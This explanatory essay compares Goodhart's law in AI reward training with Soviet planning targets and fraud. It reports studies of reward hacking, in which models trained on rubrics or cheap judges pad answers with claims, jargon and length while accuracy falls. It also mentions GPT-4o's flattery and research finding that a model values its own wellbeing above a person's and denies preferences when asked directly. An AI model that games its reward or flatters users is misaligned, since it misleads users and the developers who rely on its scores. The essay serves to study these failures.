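A test can be excellent for mild selection but useless for extreme selection. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, with true ability spread evenly from 0 to 10. A test measures everyone correctly except for ten people, chosen at random, whom it overrates by 20 points. An employer who hires the top 100 gets those ten and the best 90 of the rest, with an average ability of about 9.1. An employer who hires only the top ten gets just the overrated people, whose average ability is about 5, no better than hiring at random.

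How far it is safe to go depends on how common very large errors are. They are extremely rare under a normal distribution (the bell curve) and much more common under a power law. The table gives some of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results for errors unrelated to the goal.

| True goal | Errors | Effect of selecting harder on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps improving |
| Within fixed limits | Exponential (thinner than a power law) | The goal improves, then stays level |
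| Within fixed limits | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to its average |
| Power law | Power law with rarer extremes than the goal's | The proxy remains an excellent guide |

According to a rough rule for the dangerous cases, even a high correlation between proxy and goal provides little protection. If the correlation is 0.9 across all options, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. Developers who generate thousands of answers and keep the one with the highest score are selecting far more narrowly than the top 1%.

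In the job example, extreme selection does no worse than a lottery because the errors are unrelated to ability. If the test instead overrates the ten worst applicants, an employer who hires the ten top scorers gets the ten worst. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study errors that depend on the goal. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising as selection strengthens, which they call "benign". In their other case, extreme errors are fairly common and are largest for the worst options, and selecting on the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster in that example when extreme errors are rarer, so one has to know which options the errors favour as well as how common they are.

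Leaving a value out of the unit can be dangerous because the options that score highest may be the most overestimated. In Neth's example, the proxy is happiness (x) and the goal is happiness plus beauty (x + y), so the error is −y. The states with the most happiness have given up the most beauty, so the highest scores are also the largest overestimates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error doesn't change the ranking, so an omission that affects every option equally is harmless.

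### Curves from real training

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in language models optimised against a reward model. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller "proxy" reward models to imitate it. They measured optimisation by K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original's. The gold score at first rose in proportion to the square root of K, so doubling the gain took four times the divergence. Then it levelled off or fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The fall was smaller with larger proxy models and more training data.

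Later experiments show that this curve is common but not universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran experiments in small simulated worlds such as grids and trees, using proxies that mixed the true reward with a random one. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. The true reward can also fall from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal reasoning whose accuracy on 84 test cases fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while its proxy reward rose. By the end of training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a set of 320 cases had fallen by 43 percentage points.

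Some of the clearest recent measurements come from training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. An AI judge checks each criterion and combines the results into a single reward, the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters (small by current standards) on medical questions. Every 20 steps, two judges graded its answers to a separate set of questions: the cheap judge used in training and a stronger one that cost about 20 times as much. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

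The stronger judge's scores aren't ground truth either. But as Yang and colleagues point out, a judge that is too harsh by a constant amount would lower the whole curve without bending it downwards. They acknowledge that this argument doesn't rule out errors that change as the model changes.

These declines could come from a careless judge or from a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three judges on a stronger panel rejected. On medical questions, this share grew from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. The strong judge therefore removed most of the judging errors, and the model trained with it was still improving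 on an outside medical benchmark when training ended.

It didn't solve the second. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but equally strong judges who graded without it preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Every criterion in these rubrics awarded points for including something, and none deducted points. Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria rewarding the mere presence of content were correlated with longer answers that made more claims, though this doesn't establish that the criteria caused the change. An answer has limited room, and the model filled it with what the rubric counted. This is close to what the omitted-feature theorem predicts, although the qualities that declined stayed far above their minimum.

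### How hard to push

More data allows more optimisation, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that under simple assumptions the improvement in true reward can't exceed

σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data, p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a prompt, and σ is how much answers vary in true quality. While K is the smaller term, more optimisation can help. Once K passes the logarithm, the data can't support any further gain, and pushing harder risks a decline. Taking p as 1, an increase from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 37%. When they tested this range with a large gold model in place of people, the best achievable score followed the predicted shape closely. These comparisons all came from the gold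 model itself. If the people who make the comparisons never notice some feature of the answers, collecting more of them won't bring it into the score.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that for a sufficiently capable system the decline ends in disaster. They compare an untrained robot, which falls over harmlessly, with a highly capable one that rearranges the world to maximise an arbitrary reward. A real objective contains some information about what people want, and they calculate how much it would need to keep the capable robot safe. The minimum is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives the robot needs in case an outcome is unattainable. If picking out one outcome takes a thousand bits and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the objective needs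 about a billion bits.

This estimate relies on an assumption that makes the problem look harder than it is. In the basic version, learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. In an extended version, it gives information only about outcomes in the same cluster. People generalise much further, since anyone who knows that poisoning a river is wrong can work out the same about a lake, and trained models can generalise too. The result is therefore better evidence that danger grows with capability than of how much danger there is. Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy improves on the starting point if the system optimises it gently enough.

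The obvious remedy is to stop optimising early. In Neth's example, an optimiser that stops at 3.58 units of happiness and 3 of beauty has gained 0.58 and lost nothing. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the later drop in their setting. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest forbidding the robot to change any feature that its proxy omits, which would stop it at the same point. Neth objects that designers can hardly hold constant features they can't measure, and prefers the looser rule of stopping when things seem to be getting worse, then looking for a better proxy. Wang and colleagues report that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round brings less improvement.

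All of these remedies need some sign that the peak has passed, and a sign drawn from the proxy can't reveal what the proxy omits. Mahmoud and colleagues devised one that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the stronger panel's score. But the panel also graded by the rubric, so a developer who stopped when the measure peaked could still miss the loss of accuracy that appeared only when judges graded without the rubric.

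### What prices leave out

Market prices fail the same test. Suppose a factory can make a tonne of dye cleanly for $100, or for $90 if it dumps the waste in a river, which costs people who fish downstream $30. Dumping saves the factory $10, and the fishers' loss, which economists call an external cost, doesn't appear in its accounts. Competition is the optimiser here, because a factory that pays for the clean process has to charge more and loses customers. The river doesn't quite reach the theorem's floor, because the factory gains nothing by making extra waste to dump.

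A government can fix this and keep money as the unit. If it charges the factory $30 a tonne for dumping, the dirty process costs $120 and the factory chooses the clean one. Any charge above $10 has the same effect. A government that knows only that the damage is between $15 and $60 can therefore still get the decision right, just as the villagers could choose plan C without agreeing on the exact value of a coat. Leaving the river out of the accounts is the same as charging zero, which is outside the plausible range.

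State ownership didn't prevent such losses. To irrigate cotton, Soviet planners diverted the two rivers that feed the Aral Sea from the 1960s onwards. Cotton counted towards the plan, and water was free. The sea, once the world's fourth-largest lake, shrank to a fraction of its size, and its fishing industry collapsed.

This failure can happen with any objective that omits something valuable that competes with what it counts, whether or not it uses prices. Labour and energy accounts got costs wrong because they left out scarce inputs such as land and platinum, whereas a welfare score for AI can leave out part of what people want. Owen's valuers and Gosplan's clerks also never came close to the best plan by their own measure, and their failure to optimise fully may have protected some of what they didn't count. A training algorithm searches much more thoroughly, and it can harm what the objective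 leaves out without anyone trying to cheat.

Markets offer some protection that a single AI objective lacks. The loss appears in the accounts of the people who fish, and they can sue the factory or campaign for a law. If millions of people use one model trained on one score, the same omission affects them all, and none of them may lose enough to notice. Developers have an advantage over the irrigation planners because they can keep copies from every stage of training and return to one from before the decline. That works when a test shows the decline before release, which requires somebody to have thought of testing for what the score left out.

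## Who sets the exchange rates and how errors are corrected

When planners or AI developers add a missing value to a score, they also have to decide how much it counts. If planners add the river's fish to the dye factory's accounts, they still have to decide how many fish a tonne of dye is worth. In a market, buyers and sellers settle such rates among themselves and keep changing them. Planners and AI developers have to get their rates from somewhere else, and they need a way to notice when a rate is wrong.

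### Weights that nobody has

Planners can avoid valuing each good by fixing the proportions in which goods are produced, such as three nappies for every towel. Kantorovich called this a "given assortment". But as Shalizi points out in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, planners still have to choose the ratio. A fixed ratio also implies exchange rates that few people would accept. Once the country has 300 nappies and 100 towels, one more nappy counts for nothing unless somebody also makes more towels.

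If planners set weights instead, they need one for each of Shalizi's 12 billion combinations of product and place. Choosing one every second without a break would take about 380 years. Shalizi concludes that planners would have to make up most of the weights or generate them by some arbitrary rule. They can't aim for profit as a firm does, because profit depends on prices, which the planners themselves set.

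When citizens vote on a broad plan, officials still have to make value judgments as well as technical decisions. If citizens vote for 5% more clothing and 2% less furniture, officials must decide how to divide "clothing" between children's coats and men's suits. A dictator would do no better, since one person has no real opinion about most of the 12 million products.

Even a plan that everyone voted for could disappoint them, because people often guess wrongly about what they will want. Shalizi therefore thinks any plan needs continual feedback, above all about what sells and what doesn't. Suppose planners count a pair of boots as worth three shirts, and the shops fill up with boots while shirts run out. As with Lange's board, the stock levels show which way the rate is wrong. In 2012, Shalizi knew of no proposed substitute that provided such feedback as well as the market does.

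However, the feedback is biased, because a wish affects prices only if someone has the money to back it. Suppose a shop has one litre of milk left. A parent can pay at most $2 for it and a cat owner will pay $3, so the milk goes to the cat. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that, in theory, perfectly competitive and complete markets maximise a weighted combination of everyone's welfare, in which people who start with little get low weights. Harsanyi's theorem left the weights open, and a market sets them by wealth. Like McAllester, Shalizi would make incomes more equal.

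### What a gap in scores means

Reward models infer exchange rates from people's choices between answers, so AI developers mostly don't choose weights one at a time. A one-point lead means that about 73% of judgements favour the higher-scoring answer, so the unit measures how much people agree, not how much the difference matters.

Suppose 95% of raters prefer correct spelling to bad spelling, and 73% prefer an answer that warns about a dangerous combination of drugs, while the rest find the warning tedious. The reward model then scores an answer 2.9 points higher for good spelling and 1 point higher for the warning. If the two effects add up, it ranks a well-spelled answer without the warning above a badly spelled answer with it.

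Agreement among raters sometimes does reflect importance. If all raters want the same thing and make random mistakes, they make fewer mistakes when one answer is much better than the other. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the model then generally ranks answers by their average benefit, provided the mistakes follow the same pattern for every answer. Problems arise when raters disagree for reasons missing from the model's data, which the paper calls "hidden context".

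Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B. Sixty gain 1 each from getting A instead of B, and forty gain 3 each from getting B instead of A, so the total gain is 60 from A and 120 from B. But 60% choose A, so a reward model trained on these choices gives A a lead of about 0.4 points. A would have the same lead if the forty gained 300 each, because they would still choose B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

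One example is an AI adviser for American students applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on everyone's preferences makes the adviser mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, but the students who need the money lose a great deal.

When raters compare more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose developers add a third answer, C. The sixty people rank the answers A, B, C, and the forty rank them B, C, A.

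| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B wins | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C wins | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the developers included. The sixty raters who prefer A could put it back on top by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%. Raters who understand the rule so have a reason to misreport what they want, as Soviet managers did.

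Ignoring the strength of people's preferences also has the advantage of not favoring the people with the most extreme ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those people could be quite dangerous. Doing so would give a fanatic more say than a patient with a moderate but real need.

Mixing two kinds of judgement also creates hidden context. The team used a public dataset in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models on these judgements and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The model trained on the helpfulness judgements scored the harmful reply higher in 52% of cases. The model trained on the harmlessness judgements did so in 4%, but was no better than chance at predicting the helpfulness judgements. The model trained on both did so in 25%.

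Their alternative predicts a range of scores for each answer, which is wide where raters' judgements conflict. When they scored each answer near the bottom of its range, the rate for one version fell from 32% to 13%, and that version judged helpfulness as accurately as before. A wide range is a useful warning that people disagree, but it doesn't show whose objection matters more.

### Weights and limits

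Developers can avoid some of this by asking about each value separately. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had raters judge helpfulness and harm independently. Raters agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave a single overall verdict. One would expect this, since an overall verdict requires each rater to supply an exchange rate between the two.

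The team trained a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost model" for harm. The simplest way to combine them is with a fixed weight ν:

score = helpfulness − ν × harm

They instead set a limit on average harm and let the training find the weight. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the model learns to maximise

r − λ(c − d)

where r is average helpfulness, c is average harm and d is the limit. The multiplier λ rises while harm exceeds the limit and falls while harm is below it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also take images, gives the rule as

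ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α × λ_old × (harm in excess of the limit)

where α sets the speed of adjustment. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and harm is 2 above the limit, the multiplier rises to about 1.22. Lange's board would have raised the price of a scarce good in much the same way.

Suppose a model can answer risky questions in two ways. A frank answer scores 10 for helpfulness and 1 for harm. A cautious answer scores 4 for helpfulness and −1 for harm, where a negative score means the answer is well within safe bounds. If average harm may not exceed 0, the model does best by answering frankly half the time, for an average helpfulness of 7. The multiplier settles at 3, because helpfulness minus 3 times harm is 7 for both kinds of answer. If the developers raise the limit to 0.1, the model can be frank 55% of the time, and average helpfulness rises by 0.3. The multiplier is thus a shadow price, the helpfulness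 gained for each extra unit of permitted harm.

With a fixed weight of 2, a frank answer scores 8 and a cautious one 6, so the model is always frank, while any weight above 3 makes it always cautious. Dai and colleagues saw something similar when they tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Low and high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. The middle weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the limit, according to comparisons by GPT-4.

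The two methods respond very differently to a change in the harm scores:

| | Fixed weight of 2 | Average harm limited to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | Always frank | Frank half the time, λ = 3 |
| All harm scores multiplied by 10 | Always cautious | Frank half the time, λ = 0.3 |
| All harm scores raised by 1 | Always frank | Always cautious |

A tenfold rescaling makes the fixed penalty ten times as heavy, which reverses the model's behaviour. Under the limit, the multiplier falls to a tenth and cancels the change. (If the limit is a number other than zero, the developers have to multiply it by ten as well.)

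Scores can stretch like this without anyone intending it, because they measure how often raters agree. Suppose clearer instructions raise raters' agreement about which of two answers is more harmful from 73% to 88%. The gap between the scores doubles from 1 to 2, although neither answer is more harmful than before. If the weight on the scores stays fixed, the penalty doubles too.

A limit is instead vulnerable to a shift in the zero point, as the bottom row shows. Dai and colleagues set that point by having raters label each answer safe or unsafe under 14 categories of harm, then training the cost model to put the boundary between the two labels at zero. The exchange rate between helpfulness and harm therefore depends largely on where the raters draw that line under their instructions. As with Kantorovich's given assortment, people set the rate indirectly by choosing something that determines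 it.

Limiting an average also allows terrible individual answers. Nine answers that score −1 and one that scores 9 have an average of 0. The team would have preferred to keep every answer within the limit, but found this hard to guarantee. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a later method called HC-RLHF replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and another, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of harm. The paper's own method applies the trade-off while the model writes its answer, without changing the trained model, which should make the rate easier to revise later.

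Once harm is below the limit, the multiplier shrinks and the model gets little reward for reducing harm further, even where it could do so with almost no loss elsewhere. A fixed weight keeps rewarding every reduction. Developers who think less harm is always better might reasonably use both a limit and a fixed weight.

### Adding up several rewards

Many developers now train models on several rewards at once, such as correctness, length and formatting. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to each question and adds up the rewards for each answer. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the totals vary.

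*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this discards information. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each is rewarded on two pass-or-fail tests. If the first answer fails both tests and the second passes one, their training signals are −0.71 and +0.71. The signals are the same if the second passes both, so the model learns no more from passing two tests than from passing one.

*Decomposer* (2026) points out that a reward can also dominate because it varies more than the others, whatever weights the developers intended. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3 and the formatting reward from 0 to 1. If developers simply add the two, correctness can change the total by up to six points, and formatting by at most one.

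GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding the rewards together. Passing both tests then gives a signal of 1.41 instead of 0.71, and multiplying one reward by ten makes almost no difference. In tests of how well a small model used software tools, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

The exchange rate now depends on how much the answers differ. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, being right instead of wrong is worth about 1.9 standard deviations. If only one is correct, it is worth 4. The value is also 4 when 15 of the 16 are correct, so unlike a price, it does not consistently rise as correct answers become scarcer.

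Even with comparable scales, the weights may not have the effect developers expect. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The models quickly learned to keep answers short, which was the easier task, but at first their accuracy fell. For a model with 7 billion parameters, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers exceeded the limit, while cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

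Kantorovich's method can produce the same pattern. In the workshop example, one change in the value of the goods did not change the best plan, while another removed blankets from it. A stated weight can therefore be a poor guide to what an optimiser will give up.

Liu and colleagues got better results by rewarding a short answer only if it was also correct. On a set of competition problems, accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight on length then had more predictable effects. The condition makes sense because a short wrong answer is of little use. It would suit other pairs of goals less well, since kindness, for example, can still improve an answer that is only mostly accurate.

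### Now against later

Rewards that arrive at different times also need an exchange rate, which developers commonly set by multiplying a reward by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%. Raising the factor to 0.999 raises these figures to 90% and 37%, so a small change in the factor can decide whether distant rewards matter.

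The rate also depends on the length of a step. If engineers let a robot act twice as often, an event that was 100 steps away is now 200 steps away, and a factor of 0.99 cuts its value to 13%. To keep the old exchange rate, they have to raise the factor to about 0.995.

Limits on harm can have the same problem. The general framework behind *Safe RLHF* discounts harm as well as reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a harm of 10 that occurs after 300 steps counts as about 0.5, so it would pass a limit of 1. This matters little for the single replies that Dai and colleagues studied, but it could matter a lot for an AI agent that works for days.

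Trained models also show rates of exchange over time that nobody set. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT‑4o to choose between $1,000 now and various sums up to five years later. Its choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a sum *n* months away is worth

1 / (1 + kn)

of its immediate value. If k is 0.2, for example, $1,000 is worth $500 when it is five months away and $77 when it is sixty months away. A constant monthly discount that also halves the value in five months would leave only 24 cents after sixty.

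Under a hyperbolic curve, the exchange rate between two dates changes as they get closer. With k at 0.2 per month, $1,100 in thirteen months is worth more than $1,000 in twelve, but a year later the $1,000, now available at once, is worth more than the $1,100 due in a month. People tend to discount the future this way. An AI system that did so could abandon a sensible plan merely because time had passed.

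### Exchange rates inferred from models

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the rates at which models trade human lives. They asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of lives in different countries, and presented each pair in both orders. From the choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, then fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

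where N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for that country. The exchange rate comes from the numbers at which two countries' utilities are equal. If a is 1 for both and their values of b differ by 2.3, ten lives in one country count the same as one in the other. For GPT‑4o, they found that roughly ten American lives counted the same as one Japanese life. The model also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

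They describe such values as emerging during training without developers specifying them. They also note that the same model may deny preferring one country's population to another's when people ask it directly.

The formula can turn small differences in utility into large exchange rates. A utility gap of 1 corresponds to a ratio of 2.7 to 1 when a is 1, and 55 to 1 when a is 0.25. The wording of the question also matters. The team asked which "state of the world" a model would prefer, and a model might infer more about that world than the number of lives. Its choice would then reflect more than the value of the lives.

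*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT‑4o ranked some countries above others when it had to choose, but answered "no preference" to every comparison when that option was available. This is good evidence against a deep-seated preference, but it doesn't fully explain a rate of ten to one, because a model that values all lives equally should choose ten lives over one even when it has to choose. Some real decisions also have no neutral option, such as which patient gets a hospital's only free bed.

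The rates also depend on the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make such choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad order of outcomes stayed much the same, but the exchange rates changed by a factor of about 2.5 at the median. A rate of ten to one in an essay might be four to one, or twenty-five to one, in a news article. Traders can narrow price differences between places because they profit from buying a good where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, but nothing similar narrows the differences between a model's rates.

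It is also unclear how far these preferences guide what models do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models chose consistently. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. The researchers then gave the models writing and translation tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Independent AI judges preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better work in 77% of comparisons.

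Models might still act on such preferences when a decision directly involves those preferences, as in choosing which charity to fund. But models' preferences look less coherent in studies of behaviour than in studies of stated choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites work by Yamin and colleagues, who found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* builds on Mazeika and colleagues' method to rank people, companies and countries by the choices of newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT‑5.5. The dashboard lets a model give a brief reason before choosing, but turns off its extended thinking and excludes refusals. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 comparisons and favours one company in eight of the other ten. The company then appears to win 80% of the time, although the model usually declined to choose. Such a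 ranking can alert developers to a possible bias, but to find out how a system would allocate hospital beds, they would have to test it on that task.

### Renegotiating the reward

Developers can change a bad rate once they find it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who compared reward functions to incomplete contracts before Stanczak and colleagues did, explain why contracts have gaps. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People leave such gaps because they can't foresee everything, because writing more terms takes time and money, or because a court couldn't check whether someone had kept them. Sometimes they leave gaps deliberately and expect to renegotiate when they know more, just as AI developers can plan to revise a reward.

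On this view, a developer doesn't have to get every exchange rate right at the start. Stanczak and colleagues give the example of a rule against "harmful bias", which can't be complete because the meaning of both words depends on context. But renegotiation works best when the people hurt by bad terms can insist on new ones. A farmer who loses money on every delivery of peas will soon ask for a higher price. When an AI adviser stops mentioning the Pell Grant, the students who lose most may never learn that the grant exists, so they won't know to complain.

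Retraining can work very well for errors that developers look for. Dai and colleagues trained their model in three rounds. Before the second and third, researchers tried to provoke harmful replies and added the successful prompts to the training data. Over the three rounds, the share of replies that human raters labelled harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%, and the model also became more helpful. Gosplan rarely saw its mistakes so clearly, and it couldn't repeat a year with a corrected plan. However, the drop in harmful replies was in harms that the researchers had already thought to label.

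Feedback from users covers more but is harder to interpret. A shopper who pays $5 for a loaf gives up $5 worth of other things, whereas a user who clicks thumbs-up gives up nothing. GPT‑4o's flattery shows how badly such approval can mislead. Cancelling a subscription does involve a sacrifice, but it is a judgement on the whole model. If a shop sold only one box, containing a loaf, a coat and a heater, the owner could see from falling sales that something was wrong with the box, but not whether to add bread or take out the heater. Developers can learn more by giving different users versions that differ in only one trade-off.

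In some ways, users' feedback is better than prices. A poor user's click counts as much as a rich user's, although people who don't use the model have no say and heavy users have more. Users can also explain what was wrong with an answer, whereas manufacturers can't learn from a rise in the price of tin why it rose. Developers who read a complaint that an answer left out a dangerous drug interaction know exactly what the mistake was, but not how much longer every other answer should be to prevent such mistakes.

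The multiplier in constrained training is the closest thing to a price, because it adjusts continually and automatically to keep harm near the limit. But it responds only to the cost model's scores. If the cost model doesn't detect some kind of harm, that harm can grow while the multiplier falls. Retraining the cost model on new judgements can correct this by revising what counts as harm, so the two methods together do much of what price changes do.

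Neither method shows how much a loss matters to the person who bears it. Developers who only count choices will keep favouring answer A, however much the forty people need B. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that training on numerical ratings of each answer would recover the average benefit, which training on comparisons does not. But that works only if a rating of 3 means the same thing to everyone, and a rater who wrote 300 for a mild preference would outweigh all the others.

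## How people and AI systems game the measure

A rater who writes 300 for a mild preference gains very little, but a Soviet factory director could lose a large part of his income over a single figure. Planners judged each enterprise, and paid its managers, by success indicators, measured targets such as tonnes of steel or roubles of output, and many of the results were poor. AI developers need to know whether the fault lay in what the planners counted or in the people being measured, because a model may not have anything like a director's self-interest.

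*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) distinguishes two problems. The designer of a measure has to bring it closer to the real goal and stop the people it rewards from exploiting whatever gap remains.

### Steel by the tonne

The best-known example is probably a legend. In the story, a nail factory with a target for the number of nails makes only tiny ones, and when the planners switch to a target for weight, it makes only huge ones. The satirical magazine *Krokodil* printed a cartoon of a single gigantic nail in the 1950s, and *Newsweek* placed the factory on the Volga in 1957, but nobody seems to have traced the factory.

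Less dramatic cases have better support. Economist Alec Nove's *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (1958) helped make the subject familiar in the West, and he later called it notorious that Soviet sheet steel was heavy and thick because output was measured by weight. A chemical equipment factory in Tambov avoided switching to better models for the same reason, since they were lighter.

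Suppose a mill rolls 100 square metres of sheet an hour at any thickness, and its target is 160 tonnes. Sheet 1 millimetre thick weighs about 8 kilograms a square metre, so the mill needs 200 hours to meet the target and produces 20,000 square metres. At 2 millimetres it meets the target in 100 hours but produces only 10,000 square metres. A target in square metres would reverse the problem, because the mill could save steel by rolling the sheet too thin.

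Targets set in money could be gamed too. According to Harrison's *Forging Success* (2010), targets for food and timber were in weight or volume, but most industrial targets were in roubles at fixed plan prices. Gross output in roubles includes the cost of materials, so a factory can raise it by using more expensive materials without making more goods. If a clothing factory adds 20 roubles of work to each coat, 1,000 coats count as 50,000 roubles when the cloth costs 30 roubles a coat and as 100,000 when it costs 80.

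Soviet economists recognised three options, listed in an essay in *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*: one simple indicator, several separate ones, or a formula that combines good and bad effects in proportions that reflect economic policy. The formula produces a single number using exchange rates set by planners, and it is the closest of the three to a reward function.

### The last one per cent

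The way planners paid managers did damage whatever unit the plan used. Joseph Berliner, who interviewed Soviet emigrants for a 1957 book, found that a director who missed the monthly plan by one percentage point lost a bonus of 20% to 50% of basic salary, and in some cases up to 200%. With a salary of 1,000 roubles and a bonus of 40%, a director earned 1,000 roubles for reaching anywhere from 80% to 99% of the plan and 1,400 for reaching 100%.

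Berliner's informants said that managers often "prolonged" the month by counting output from the start of the next one. Harrison found a wartime example in the archives. Tank factory no. 255 in Chelyabinsk reported on 31 August 1943 that it had fulfilled its August plan, but did not fulfil it until 15 September. It therefore ended September 44% short of that month's plan. The local party secretary told the director to catch up quietly, and on 2 October the factory reported fulfilling 100.3% of the plan. A minister then congratulated it on winning third prize in a national competition. The workers knew the prize was undeserved and grumbled, which was probably how the scheme came to light.

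Other managers never expected to catch up. In 1960 officials in the Ovruch district of Ukraine gave farms receipts for 2,000 tonnes of potatoes that the farms had not delivered. The state paid the farms 340 roubles a tonne, and the farms agreed to pay back 700 a tonne if the potatoes didn't arrive by spring. The potatoes didn't arrive, so the farms paid back 1.4 million roubles after receiving 680,000. People in eastern Ukraine went hungry, but the farms' records showed potatoes sold, and the procurement office's records showed potatoes bought and resold at the planned margin.

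This worked because the buyer also had a target to meet. A customer who needed the goods would normally have exposed a false delivery, but here both sides could fulfil their plans on paper. Changing the unit would not have helped, since they could have recorded nonexistent potatoes in calories or labour hours as easily as in tonnes.

Harrison studied 59 trials from 1946 and 1947 and 88 cases that Communist Party investigators upheld between 1943 and 1962. Where the records give a figure, the falsified amount averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases. These frauds were all exposed, so they don't show how much a typical manager lied. Former officials told interviewers that small falsifications were common and large ones rare and dangerous. Harrison infers that the files contain only a small part of the fraud, and that most of it was petty.

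Nove suggested in 1956 that cheating might at least inflate reports by the same proportion each year, so that growth rates would still be right. If every report is 5% too high, growth from 100 to 110 appears as growth from 105 to 115.5, which is still 10%. But if the exaggeration rises from 5% to 10%, the second figure becomes 121 and growth appears to be about 15%. Harrison's cases count against Nove's suggestion, at least for large frauds, because they came in waves, with the largest in 1960, and the frauds were bigger in years when there were more of them.

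### How success raised the target

Managers also had reasons to produce less than they could. Planners often based next year's target on this year's result, which economists call the ratchet effect. Suppose a manager earns 1 for every unit above the target and loses 1 for every unit below it. Each year the target moves by half the gap between the last result and the last target. The manager makes one extra unit in the first year and then goes back to normal:

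| Year | Rise in the target | Effect on the manager's pay | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | −0.0625 | 0.0625 |

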